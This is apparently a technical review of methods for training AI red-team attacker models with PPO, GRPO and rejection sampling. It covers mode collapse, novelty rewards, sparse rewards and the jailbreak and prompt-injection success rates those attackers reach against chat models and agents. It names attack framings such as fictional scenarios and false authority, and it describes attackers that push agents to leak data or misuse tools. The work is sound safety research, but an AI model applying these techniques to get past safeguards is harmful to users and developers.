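OpenAI's GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, so frozen GPT-5.5 is the natural baseline. Wallace describes a test in which both models tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. Both used the same tools, could carry lessons from one attempt to the next, and had three runs each. For the same number of tokens written, they made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red succeeded on harder ones. If this pattern holds more generally, tests made up of easy behaviors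 will understate the value of training.

The strength of an untrained baseline also depends on how it searches. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a frozen attacker that could see the results of its earlier attempts succeeded more often than best-of-n search with the same number of queries. Hu and colleagues found the reverse for PAIR and TAP, two older methods that feed results back to the attacker. Both had average success rates below 15%, far behind frozen best-of-n search. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiments had only 7 billion parameters, and a small model may be worse at learning from feedback in its prompt. Best-of-n search may therefore be too weak a baseline when the attacker is a strong model.

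*David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports one of the largest gains. Its reinforcement learning attacker, Slingshot, succeeded on 67.0% of attempts at very difficult unseen tasks, compared with 1.7% for a model that had only a prompt describing attack strategies. With ten attempts per task, Slingshot succeeded at least once on 80.4% of tasks and the prompted model on 15.0%, so Slingshot's success rate was 39 times as high with one attempt but only about five times as high with ten. Slingshot's successes were also concentrated on certain tasks. It failed all ten attempts on about a fifth of the tasks, which would almost never happen if it had a 67% chance on every task.

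Two studies of multi-turn attackers measure the effect of reinforcement learning separately from that of the supervised stage before it. In one, *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, reinforcement learning raised the attack success rate over the supervised attacker's by an average of 44.5 percentage points across 12 targets, and by 69.5 points against Claude 4 Sonnet. The supervised attacker was trained to imitate existing conversations rather than its own successful attacks, so the gap doesn't measure reinforcement learning's advantage over rejection sampling.

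*PsychJail* (2026) includes the opposite ablation, which removes the initial supervised training. Without it, the GRPO attacker succeeded 66.5% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with over 90% for the full method. Reinforcement learning therefore does not account for the whole result of such a system.

### The missing test

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to compare repeated filtering with PPO or GRPO for training attackers with equal compute. The closest substitute is Chaudhry's experiment on counting problems, where GRPO led by 8 to 11 points.

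An untrained baseline can't replace a filtered one. One round of filtering made little difference in Chaudhry's experiment, leaving accuracy between 65.9% and 69.6%, compared with 67.3% for the untrained model. Attackers seem to gain more from filtering. One round more than doubled the success rate for Perez and colleagues, and Srivastava and colleagues raised theirs from 14.7% to 42.1% by fine-tuning on few-shot successes. A policy-gradient attacker's lead over an untrained model is therefore likely to be larger than its lead over a filtered one.

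Success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable either. ADV-LLM, trained with five rounds of filtering, succeeded on 68% of first attempts against Llama 3. Jailbreak-R1, trained with reinforcement learning, had a 6% success rate against Llama-3-8B in the Red-TTT experiments. The gap can't be attributed to the training method alone, because ADV-LLM's search used the target's output probabilities and the two tests used different criteria for success.

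A fair test would have to choose the number of filtering rounds carefully. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trained attackers with repeated rounds of DPO. Several rounds were necessary, but too many made performance drop sharply. Rejection sampling may behave differently because, unlike DPO, it doesn't train against the worse prompts. A developer should still use held-out behaviors to decide when to stop, and apply the same rule to the policy-gradient attacker.

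The test should also separate improvements in the attacks from a greater willingness to write them. Many attackers start as safety-trained models that sometimes refuse to write an attack. In two cases that Hu and colleagues examined closely, the original attacker refused at first, and Red-TTT had to overcome this before any prompt could work. Either training method could probably remove such refusals. Chaudhry ran a control for a similar problem, rewarding a model for stating a final answer whether or not it was correct. Accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, at least half of the gain that GRPO achieved with the real reward. For attackers, the equivalent control would reward any well-formed prompt on the right topic.

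An inexpensive first comparison could use Red-TTT. A researcher could keep its reward and its 15 rounds of eight prompts, but fine-tune the adapter only on the best prompts found so far. Both versions would start from the same attacker, generate 120 prompts per behavior and make the same number of updates, so any difference in success would come from how they learn from the scores.

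## Why trained attackers repeat themselves and what restores variety

An attacker can reach a high success rate by repeating one or a few nearly identical prompts. This is called mode collapse, and it has appeared in attackers trained with A2C, PPO and GRPO. Rejection sampling probably causes it too. Adding randomness to the attacker's wording has helped little. Rewarding prompts that differ from earlier ones has helped more, and so has giving the attacker many separate goals.

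### Why a second success earns nothing

The expected reward doesn't measure variety. If prompts A and B both always work for a behavior, an attacker that already writes A gains nothing by discovering B. If B works slightly less often than A, using B instead of A lowers the expected reward.

When A and B work equally well, the objective is neutral between them, but the policy gradient isn't. Suppose the attacker writes A with probability 0.10, B with probability 0.02 and useless prompts the rest of the time. Each of the three patterns has an adjustable weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight. The gradient for a pattern's weight is

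π(x) · (R(x) − J),

where R(x) is the pattern's success rate and J the attacker's overall success rate. Because the gradient is proportional to π(x), A's weight rises five times as fast as B's. If the attacker follows the gradient exactly, the odds of A against B grow from 5 : 1 to about 12 : 1 by the time half its prompts succeed, and to 33 : 1 when 90% do. The early favorite takes over without being any better.

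Fine-tuning on successes at first shifts the odds in the same direction, but a perfect fit returns them to 5:1, the ratio among the successes. Filtering has this advantage only when the patterns work equally well.

A KL penalty preserves variety only if it is strong enough. Suppose attack A succeeds 90% of the time and attack B 80%. With a penalty of weight α, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(0.1/α). This factor is about 1.6 when α is 0.2 but almost 500 million when α is 0.005.

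*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld et al., 2024) gives two reasons for this repetition. Maximizing reward drives the attacker toward a fixed answer, and nothing in the objective directs it toward prompts it hasn't tried. Adding randomness addresses only the first problem, since the attacker can keep choosing at random among the same few prompts.

### AdvGRPO and the limits of entropy

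Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers trained with their GRPO method, AdvGRPO, settled on a narrow set of framings. In the prompts they published, the attacker almost always presented its request as material for a thriller or crime novel and varied only the phrasing.

Two attempted remedies act on the attacker's token entropy. One rewards higher entropy in the first five tokens, where the attacker tends to commit to an approach. The other, called OPEFO, rescales each token's part of the update so that changes that raise entropy balance those that lower it. Three 14-billion-parameter attackers trained for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, and each wrote eight prompts for every test behavior.

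| Remedy | Token entropy | ASR | Self-BLEU (higher means more repetition) | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 1.60 | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 1.17 | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made the prompts somewhat more varied but lowered the attacker's success rate by about ten points. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the prompts and found documentaries, training courses and consultants alongside the novels, but every prompt still placed the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. The bonus was also hard to tune, because raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker's text incoherent.

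Token entropy measures how much an attacker's wording varies, so it can be high even when the attacker uses only one strategy. An attacker that can choose among ten wordings at each of 20 places in a template can write 10²⁰ different prompts that a developer would count as one attack.

Training against a narrow attacker may also leave a target vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Training a target alongside the 14-billion-parameter attacker reduced the success rate of attacks on one safety benchmark from 23.7% to 1.7%. On a collection of jailbreaks written by real users, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the weaker result, but they didn't test this by training against a more varied attacker.

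### How much variety Tava's attackers lost

The comparison of entropy remedies didn't include an untrained attacker, so it can't show how much variety training removed. Tava measured this in three runs, training a target alongside each attacker. At regular intervals, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 behaviors outside the training set. Tava used these prompts to calculate what share of the untrained attacker's spread remained.

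After 24 updates, the three attackers kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial spread. On the same sets of prompts, their first attempts succeeded 85%, 58% and 77% of the time, up from 4% or less before training. The share of near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.95) rose from at most 5% to between 13% and 21%.

The spread didn't fall steadily. In one run it rose to 141% of its initial value after the first update, and in another to 166% after the second. A developer who measured variety only early in training could have concluded that reinforcement learning increases it.

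The types of successful attacks also changed. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for 14% of successes over the first three updates and 63% over the last three. Its share at the last update differed between runs, at 79% in the first and 32% in the third, although the two attackers had lost about the same amount of spread.

Tava stopped training after seeing that the spread in every run had fallen clearly below 75%, the threshold set in advance for a loss of diversity. Choosing when to stop based on the results can make the loss look more certain than it is. The agreement among the runs is still good evidence that the attackers' prompts became less varied, at least on this set of behaviors.

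### Where the narrowing comes from

In the follow-up, Tava trained three more attackers to find the cause. One trained alongside a target that also learned, one attacked a frozen target, and one trained like the first but at half the learning rate. Each success rate in the table is the share of all test prompts that worked against the untrained target.

| Run | Spread kept, 12 updates | Spread kept, 24 updates | Success, 12 updates | Success, 24 updates |
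|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target also learns | 89.1% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 83.7% |
| Frozen target | 49.6% | 51.9% | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| Target also learns, half learning rate | 99.5% | 70.5% | 16.3% | 53.4% |

Training the target seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. The attacker trained at half the learning rate kept the most variety but had also learned the least, so Tava compared the attackers at similar success rates. When 40% to 50% of prompts worked, the average spread was 93% with a learning target, 68% with a frozen one and 75% at half the learning rate. Slower training didn't produce a more varied attacker of the same strength, although each average comes from only one to four measurements.

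The study tested six possible causes.

| Possible cause | What Tava found | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The target learns to resist some attacks, leaving fewer that work | The attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen target | Not necessary for narrowing |
| Some kinds of attack work better than others | Prompts closest to an earlier success worked 10 to 14 points more often than other prompts | Present in every run, source unknown |
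| Rewarding successes makes similar attacks more common | Successes were less varied than all attacks, and the reward placed no value on variety | Fits the evidence, not tested directly |
| Each update uses a random subset of at most 512 prompts | The subset was as varied as the full set | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | The run with only small updates also narrowed | Ruled out as the main cause |
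| The diversity measure is misleading | Adjusting for length recovered 5 to 14 points of spread | Explains part of the loss |

The second and third causes probably work together. In the run where the target also learned, the most common four-word opening appeared in at most 16% of training prompts between updates 7 and 11, and in at least 83% over the last four updates. Late in training, prompts with that opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. GRPO scores each prompt relative to the others in its group, so alternatives that succeeded about half the time could still be below average. Between updates 17 and 21, prompts without the common opening had average advantages of −0.12 to −0.18, so on balance training made them less likely.

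To confirm this explanation, a researcher would have to change the reward and see whether variety returned. Tava left the reward unchanged and didn't measure how the updates affected the probabilities of particular prompts. It is also unclear why some attacks worked better. They may have exploited a weakness in the target or a preference of the judge.

Each version had only one run. The frozen-target and learning-target runs had identical settings until the second update, yet their spreads already differed by 16 percentage points. The frozen-target attacker's low value after 12 updates is more convincing, because the four attackers trained at the full rate against a learning target kept between 70% and 89% at that point. The three-point gap after 24 updates is too small to show that either version ends up more varied.

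### Would rejection sampling avoid the problem?

One of Tava's findings bears directly on rejection sampling. In all 72 updates across the three original runs, the successful prompts were less varied than the full set of valid prompts for the same behaviors. Over each run's first three updates, the spread of the successful prompts averaged 73%, 77% and 87% of the full set's, respectively. The 72 comparisons come from only three attackers, so they are far from independent.

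A training set filtered for success would therefore start out narrower than the attacker that wrote it. Training on it would presumably narrow the attacker too, but this is an inference, because Tava trained with GRPO rather than filtering. As a rough illustration, suppose each round's successes have 85% of the spread of all prompts generated in that round, and fine-tuning reproduces that spread exactly. Three rounds would leave 61% of the original spread, about as much as Tava's attackers kept after 24 GRPO updates. Real fine-tuning is less exact, and a developer can widen the next round's samples by raising the sampling temperature, as Sun and colleagues did early in training ADV-LLM.

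Filtering would also have changed the mix of strategies. Over the first three updates, hypothetical framing made up 7% to 8% of all prompts but 10% to 18% of successes. If the generator had learned to match the successful prompts perfectly, one round of filtering would have multiplied the strategy's share by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect would have been much weaker late in training. If 15% of prompts lack the common opening and succeed 52% of the time, while the rest succeed 62% of the time, filtering lowers their share only to 13%.

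Neither method preserves variety by default. It is still unclear which one loses more variety at the same attack strength. The reasoning experiments suggest that training only on successes reduces entropy faster, but AdvGRPO shows that entropy is a poor indicator of the number of distinct strategies.

### Rewarding novelty

The most direct remedy is to pay the attacker for a second, different success. Hong and colleagues did this in CRT, which adds an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards to the usual objective:

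E[ r(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀) − λ_E · log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x) ].

Here B₁ is minus the prompt's Self-BLEU score against all prompts the attacker has written during training, and B₂ is minus the sum of its cosine similarities to them. B₁ penalizes repeated wording, and B₂ penalizes repeated meaning. Each repetition makes a prompt less novel, so repeating an old success gradually earns less reward relative to finding a new one. NVIDIA's diversity reward didn't fall with repetition in this way because it compared attacks with a fixed set.

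Hong and colleagues used PPO to train 137-million-parameter GPT-2 attackers, with three random seeds per method. In the first test, the attacker added a few words to the start of a movie review to make another GPT-2 model continue it with toxic text. CRT succeeded about as often as ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were much more varied on both measures. Against models that follow instructions, CRT's prompts were more varied and succeeded more often, so exploring new prompts can evidently help an attacker find stronger ones.

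"Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models" also tested an attacker that earned a bonus when the target's replies were varied. That attacker's prompts were less varied than CRT's, which suggests that a developer who wants varied prompts should reward variety in the prompts themselves.

All these results count every prompt written during training. An attacker that exhausts one trick and then moves to another can score well even if it writes only one kind of prompt at any given time. Such counts are fine for a developer who wants a collection of attacks, but they reveal little about how varied the finished attacker's prompts are.

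Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a similar reward for AdvGRPO, based on whether a strategy differs from others in the same group or from earlier ones. They also suggest giving the attacker several different instructions during training, but they tested neither idea.

### Treating harm as a requirement

With a novelty reward, the developer has to choose how heavily to weight novelty against harm. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced this fixed weighting with a constraint in *DiveR-CT*. Their attacker maximizes variety while keeping its average harm score above a chosen level. They argue that a red team has little reason to prefer a reply that scores 0.96 for harm over one that scores 0.83.

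DiveR-CT solves

max over π, min over λ, μ ≥ 0 of E[ N(x) + λ · (h(y) − τ) − μ · (g(x) − γ) ],

where N(x) combines the novelty, entropy and KL terms, h(y) is the harm score, g(x) measures gibberish, and τ and γ are the required level of harm and the limit on gibberish. Like the gibberish weight μ, λ rises only while the attacker misses its requirement. Once the attacker is harmful enough, further harm earns little and novelty dominates.

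DiveR-CT's second change is to base the novelty reward on only the 16 nearest neighbors of each prompt. CRT compares each prompt with the attacker's entire history, so the attacker can repeat an unusual prompt and lose little reward. Suppose it has written 10,000 prompts and finds one whose average distance from them is 0.9. After 100 repetitions, the average distance is still 0.89, so the prompt looks almost as novel as before. Under DiveR-CT, the distance would be zero after 16 repetitions, because all 16 neighbors would be copies of the prompt.

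Zhao and colleagues tuned CRT to match the success rates of different versions of DiveR-CT, which makes the comparison unusually fair. They ran each method three times against a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Higher values mean more variety in every diversity column. The Vendi score rises with the effective number of distinct prompts in a set.

| Attacker | ASR | Variety of wording | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score for meaning |
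|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| CRT | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, τ = 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| CRT, less weight on harm | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, τ = 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from rewarding novelty, since CRT's prompts were far more varied than ordinary reinforcement learning's at almost the same success rate. DiveR-CT added a smaller but consistent gain. Giving CRT the nearest-neighbor reward closed about 40% of the gap in Vendi score between CRT and DiveR-CT, at a success rate of roughly 45% to 49%, so DiveR-CT's constraint probably accounts for much of the rest.

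The constraint also made success easier to control. DiveR-CT's success rates were 87%, 69% and 49% with τ at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. CRT's success rate fell sharply against the better-defended Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct because its weight on harm was fixed, whereas DiveR-CT could raise λ.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the extra variety was useful. For each method, they fine-tuned a copy of the target to refuse that method's successful attacks, then tested it on three outside collections of attacks. The copy trained on DiveR-CT's prompts resisted best, followed by the one trained on CRT's. This result is more persuasive than a higher diversity score because the developer's goal is a safer target.

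### Separate goals and repeated attempts

Beutel and colleagues get some of the variety before training the attacker. A language model writes thousands of goals, or extracts them from existing human attacks, and gives each goal its own criterion for success. The attacker must pursue the goal it receives, so it can't return to the easiest one every time.

Giving attackers a goal for each prompt doesn't by itself prevent repetition. Tava's attackers also had to elicit a specific behavior with every prompt, but the average distance between prompts for different behaviors fell from 0.23 to 0.14 in the run where the target learned too. The attackers used nearly the same template for many behaviors.

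Beutel and colleagues therefore let the attacker make several attempts at each goal, five during training and ten in the tests. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and earns more for a new attempt that differs from them. The total reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_style × R_length.

R_example rewards similarity to a sample attack for the goal and applies only to the first attempt. R_length penalizes long prompts. From the second attempt on, the attacker also earns

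R_style = 1 − max sim( s(x), s(xₜ) ),

where xₜ ranges over its earlier attempts and s(x) is the style part of the prompt's embedding. They then rescale this score within each batch.

Multiplying the success and novelty scores gives the attacker a high reward only for attacks that are both successful and new. A novel failure or a repeated success earns zero, whereas adding the scores could give either one a reward of 1.

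The table shows results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal. Each trained method had three runs.

| Attacker | Success | Mean embedding distance | Style distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| CRT's novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
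| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate was 17 points lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but its style distance was almost ten times as large. Success here meant only that a general moderation system flagged the reply. Judged by the goals' own criteria, the attackers with several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the one trained on single attempts. Most had learned to elicit something objectionable while ignoring the assigned goal. In a further test with one run per version, the similarity reward contributed more to variety than the goal-specific criterion did.

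The prompt-injection test gives better evidence for separate goals, because the goal's own criterion was the only measure of success. The full method raised the success rate in this test from 2% to 35%, while the mean embedding distance fell only from 0.23 to 0.20 and the style distance from 0.78 to 0.62. Beutel and colleagues had no general judge for these attacks, so they couldn't train an ordinary reinforcement learning attacker for comparison.

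### Where the diversity measures disagree

Attacks from models trained with CRT appeared varied in Hong and colleagues' experiments but fairly uniform in those of Beutel and colleagues. This may be partly because the two groups counted different prompts. Hong and colleagues included every prompt written during training, whereas Beutel and colleagues tested the finished attacker, which always chose its most likely next token. The models and tasks also differed.

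Optimizing one diversity measure can make it less predictive of the others. When Zhao and colleagues changed DiveR-CT's reward to compare each prompt with the full history instead of its 16 nearest neighbors, the mean embedding distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but the other three diversity scores fell. The modified reward targets that mean distance, so the attacker could raise it by moving toward outliers without producing a wider range of prompts. Some of these differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

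Longer prompts tend to look less varied, which also complicates the comparison. All three attackers in the follow-up learned to write longer prompts, so Tava again recalculated the spread among prompts of similar length, using two sets from each finished attacker.

| Run | First set | First set, adjusted | Second set | Second set, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target also learns | 55% | 68% | 52% | 54% |
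| Frozen target | 52% | 57% | 56% | 62% |
| Half learning rate | 71% | 84% | 71% | 82% |

Every trained attacker still lost variety after the adjustment, but the size of the loss is uncertain. For the attacker in the first row, the adjustment added 13 points on one set and two on the other. Most of the trained attackers' prompts fell into the longest category, which left few shorter ones to compare with the untrained attacker's.

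Extra length can also make prompts look more varied. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized long prompts. A developer should compare prompts of similar length, and read a sample of them, before concluding that a remedy worked.

### Choosing varied samples for fine-tuning

A developer using rejection sampling can apply several of these ideas when choosing which successes to keep. The studies above didn't test them this way, so their effect on attackers trained with rejection sampling is uncertain.

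**Removing near-duplicates** is the simplest option, and *Jailbreak-Zero* already does this before training on preference pairs, but it would probably not be enough. At the end of Tava's first study, at most 21% of prompts counted as near-duplicates, even though the attackers had lost more than a third of their spread. Most of the repetition came from prompts that shared an approach but differed enough to pass the filter.

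**Capping the number of successes kept for each strategy** addresses this more directly. Over the last three updates of the three runs, Tava's attackers produced 5,616 successes, 63% of which used hypothetical framing. A cap of 600 would have kept about 2,360 successes and reduced that share to 25%. It couldn't have restored strategies that no longer appeared among the successes, such as false claims of authority. The developer would also need reliable strategy labels and some check for repetition within each strategy.

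A cap makes the attacker less effective. In the earlier example, with patterns that succeed 50% and 10% of the time, three rounds of ordinary filtering raised the overall success rate to 47%. If the developer instead keeps equal numbers of successes from the two patterns, each stays at half of the attacker's prompts and the overall success rate is 30%, which is 17 points lower.

**Selecting by distance** would adapt DiveR-CT's approach. The developer would keep only prompts above a harm threshold, then repeatedly add the one farthest from its nearest neighbor among those already chosen. This rule needs no strategy labels, but it favors outliers, which may include gibberish and prompts the judge scored wrongly, so the developer would need to check each prompt's quality separately.

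**Separate goals and repeated attempts** also carry over to rejection sampling. The developer can keep an equal number of successes for each goal. To teach the attacker to vary its approach, the developer can include its earlier attempts in the input and fine-tune it only on later successes that differ from them. MART's attacker learned from pairs of old and new prompts, but its filter didn't require the new prompt to use a different approach.

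Selection can't reproduce everything a novelty reward does. With CRT's additive reward, an unusual prompt can earn a positive advantage even if it fails, which draws the attacker toward unexplored kinds of attack. A filter that keeps only successes discards that prompt. The developer could keep some novel failures, but that would train the attacker to imitate prompts that don't work.

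## When almost every attack fails

Rejection sampling trains only on successful attacks, and an untrained attacker may produce almost none against a well-defended target. The reward is then sparse, meaning it is zero for nearly every prompt. Policy-gradient training has the same problem, because a batch of failures gives little or no information about how to improve the attacker. Drawing more samples helps both methods, and rejection sampling makes it easier to accumulate rare successes. If the attacker never succeeds, the developer has to change the reward or start with an easier task.

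### The chance of a group without a success

Suppose each prompt for a behavior succeeds independently with probability p. A group of G prompts contains no success with probability

(1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate p | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 52% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 94% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 97% |

With 16 prompts per group, just over half the groups contain no success when each prompt has a 4% chance of succeeding, and more than 98% contain none when the chance is 0.1%. GRPO gets no update from these groups because every advantage is zero, and a filter that keeps only successes gets no training data from them.

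Replacing the group average with a value model changes little. If the value model predicts a score of 0.04 and all 16 prompts score zero, each prompt gets an advantage of −0.04. PPO then makes all of them slightly less likely, but the scores provide no information about what would work better. Once the value model learns to predict zero, the advantages become zero too.

GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every prompt succeeds. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. The probability of that is

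1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ.

The last term is negligible early in training but matters once some behaviors become easy. Rejection sampling can still train on a group in which every attack succeeds, but it learns little from a behavior the attacker has already mastered.

### How many groups had a learning signal

In Tava's first study, the share of informative groups rose from 39% to 89% as the median success rate rose from 4.2% over the first three updates to 40.1% over the last three. Tava's follow-up reports that the same three runs included 110,592 attacks, of which 28,012 succeeded and 82,240 belonged to informative groups. The table compares these figures with the formula for G = 16.

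| Period | Success rate | Informative groups, formula | Informative groups, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three updates | 4.2% | 50% | 39% |
| Last three updates | 40.1% | over 99.9% | 89% |
| All 72 updates | 25.3% | 99% | 74% |

The formula overestimates the share every time because it assumes all behaviors are equally hard. The probability of an informative group rises steeply when p is small and then flattens, so easy behaviors can't make up for the groups lost on hard ones. For example, if half the behaviors had a success rate of 8.4% and the other half zero, the average would still be 4.2%, but only 38% of groups would be informative. That is almost exactly what Tava observed early in training. A developer should therefore count informative groups directly instead of estimating them from the average success rate.

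Tava's attackers started with enough successes to learn from. The experiment was designed to skip any update with fewer than 64 prompts from informative groups (four groups of 16) and to stop a run after six consecutive skips. No update fell below that minimum. If all 96 behaviors had been equally hard, the expected number of informative groups would have dropped to four at a success rate of about 0.27%, roughly a fifteenth of the attackers' starting rate. Against a somewhat more robust target, the same experiment could have stopped before it produced anything.

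### Saving up rare successes

Filtering separates sampling from training, so at a success rate of 0.1%, a developer can sample 100,000 prompts, collect about 100 successes and fine-tune on them for several passes. Policy-gradient training is normally on-policy, so each update uses only prompts from the current attacker. A batch of 1,536 prompts, the size Tava used, would contain one or two successes on average and none at all about a fifth of the time. The attacker would learn from any successes in the batch, and the developer would then discard them.

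The two methods need about the same number of samples to find each success. Some versions of GRPO replace uninformative groups with newly sampled ones until the batch is full. At a success rate of 0.1%, it takes about 63 groups of 16, or roughly 1,000 prompts, to get one informative group. Filtering also needs 1,000 prompts per success. Its advantage is that it can reuse successes and delay an update until there are enough of them to make it reliable.

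Tava's runs give an idea of how much data on-policy training discards. Each update was capped at 512 prompts, so training used only 36,656 of the 82,240 prompts from informative groups, and used each of them only once. A rejection-sampling filter could have kept all 28,012 successes and reused them in later rounds.

A replay buffer, which stores earlier samples and mixes them into new batches, gives policy-gradient training some of the same benefit. Red-TTT's gains, for example, depended on replaying its best earlier prompts. The buffer should hold mainly successes, because old failures can destabilize training.

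Pooling has limits too, even if the developer caps the number of successes from easy behaviors. Training for many passes on a few prompts will teach the attacker to repeat them. If the target is also learning, older successes may no longer work. Pooling also doesn't help with a behavior that the attacker never elicits.

### Partial credit for failed attacks

A graded reward can distinguish between failures. If the target refuses one prompt outright and gives a vague partial answer to another, a score from 0 to 1 can rank the second prompt higher. GRPO can then compute nonzero advantages even though neither prompt succeeded. Red-TTT, for example, relies on a graded reward.

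Standardizing the scores within each group means a tiny difference can produce as strong an update as a large one. If half the prompts in a group score 0.50 and the other half 0.52, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as when half the prompts fail and half succeed. This happens even if the difference is only noise in the judge's scores.

A graded reward can also remain sparse. Bullwinkel and colleagues score a refusal close to zero, so a target that always refuses gives their attacker almost no information. They separately score the attacker's prompt for coherence, use of the assigned strategy and faithfulness to the behavior. When all the replies in a group are equally firm refusals, the reply score contributes nothing and the prompt score alone determines the update. The attacker keeps learning, but at that stage it learns to write prompts that look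 like good attacks.

#### Graded and 0-or-1 rewards compared

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward directly in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, with five random seeds each. They used PPO to train a small network to choose one of five kinds of edit, which a separate language model then made to the prompt. The graded reward was the average similarity in meaning between the target's replies and reference replies from a model without safety training. The 0-or-1 reward was 1 if the similarity exceeded 0.7. The table gives success rates.

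| Target | Unmodified requests | 0-or-1 reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The graded reward did about four points better on the two Llama models, but the confidence intervals overlap. On the other two targets, the 0-or-1 reward did 10 to 17 points better, with no overlap. Mohammedalamen and colleagues name dense (graded) rewards as a main driver of success, but these results don't support that as a general rule. A further test, in which they added safeguard models to screen the prompts and replies, supports it better. The graded reward did better there in every combination, although the training runs were shorter.

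They suggest that a graded reward helps when the target refuses so often that successes are rare, and hurts when successes are common enough to learn from and similarity is a poor substitute for them. The results with safeguards fit this explanation. The results without safeguards fit less well, because unmodified requests worked less often on Qwen3-4B than on Llama-3.2-3B, though both rates are imprecise. The test also favored the 0-or-1 reward, because it counted a reply as a success if the similarity was at least 0.7 and the reply contained no refusal phrase, which is almost the same criterion as the reward.

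Two further changes didn't help the agent. Adding a one-time bonus to the graded reward for reaching a similarity threshold gave no measurable gain on any target. Giving the agent ten edits to choose from instead of five lowered the success rate, presumably because it had more options to explore with the same number of samples.

#### Rewarding the quality of an attempt

*David vs. Goliath* tested a graded reward for an attacker that writes its own messages. Its attacker, Slingshot, tries to make an AI agent use a tool in a way the agent would normally refuse. The environment checks whether the agent did so, which gives a reliable reward of 0 or 1. A judge model adds up to one point for how coherent the attempt was, whether or not it succeeded. The total is

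R = (R_success + R_shape) × penalties,

where the penalties are factors below 1 for refusals, ended conversations and gibberish. If R_shape is zero, every failed attempt scores exactly zero, because the penalties have nothing to reduce. With R_shape, a coherent failure scores more than an incoherent one, and a failure without a refusal scores more than one with a refusal.

| | With the judge's score | Without it |
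|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Success within ten attempts | 80.4% | 63.6% |
| Refusals | 10.0% | 14.9% |

The attacker without the judge's score also stopped improving earlier. But the attacker with the score had trained on conversations of up to three turns, while the other had trained on single messages. In a separate comparison of the two formats, peak success during training was 77.4% for conversations and 73.1% for single messages. The format could therefore account for up to about half of the 8.5-point difference in single-attempt success, but it is less likely to explain the 17-point difference over ten attempts. The ten-attempt difference suggests that the judge's score mainly helped on tasks where the attacker otherwise found no successful approach.

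Even without the score, the attacker did far better than the untrained model, so most of Slingshot's improvement didn't depend on partial credit.

#### Graded scores in a filter

Filtering can also use graded scores, but only if the developer keeps near misses, as best-of-n selection does. The risk is that fine-tuning treats a near miss the same as a real success. Under GRPO, a near miss loses its positive advantage once its group contains enough better prompts, whereas with filtering it stays in the training set until the developer removes it. It therefore makes sense to raise the threshold each round and discard old data that falls below it. A score for prompt quality works as an additional filter on successes, but it can't be used alone to identify which prompts bring the attacker closer to a success.

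### Giving failures less weight

When successes are rare, the weight given to failures also matters. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HPO* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to identify the cause of a fault in a mobile network, a task unrelated to red teaming. The model wrote eight answers to each question and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The researchers used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and multiplied the negative advantages by a weight between 0 and 1.

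| Weight on failures | Final reward | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (successes only) | 0.71 | 16 tokens |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 tokens |
| 1 (full weight) | 0.72 | 696 tokens |
| Adjusted during training | 0.84 | 686 tokens |

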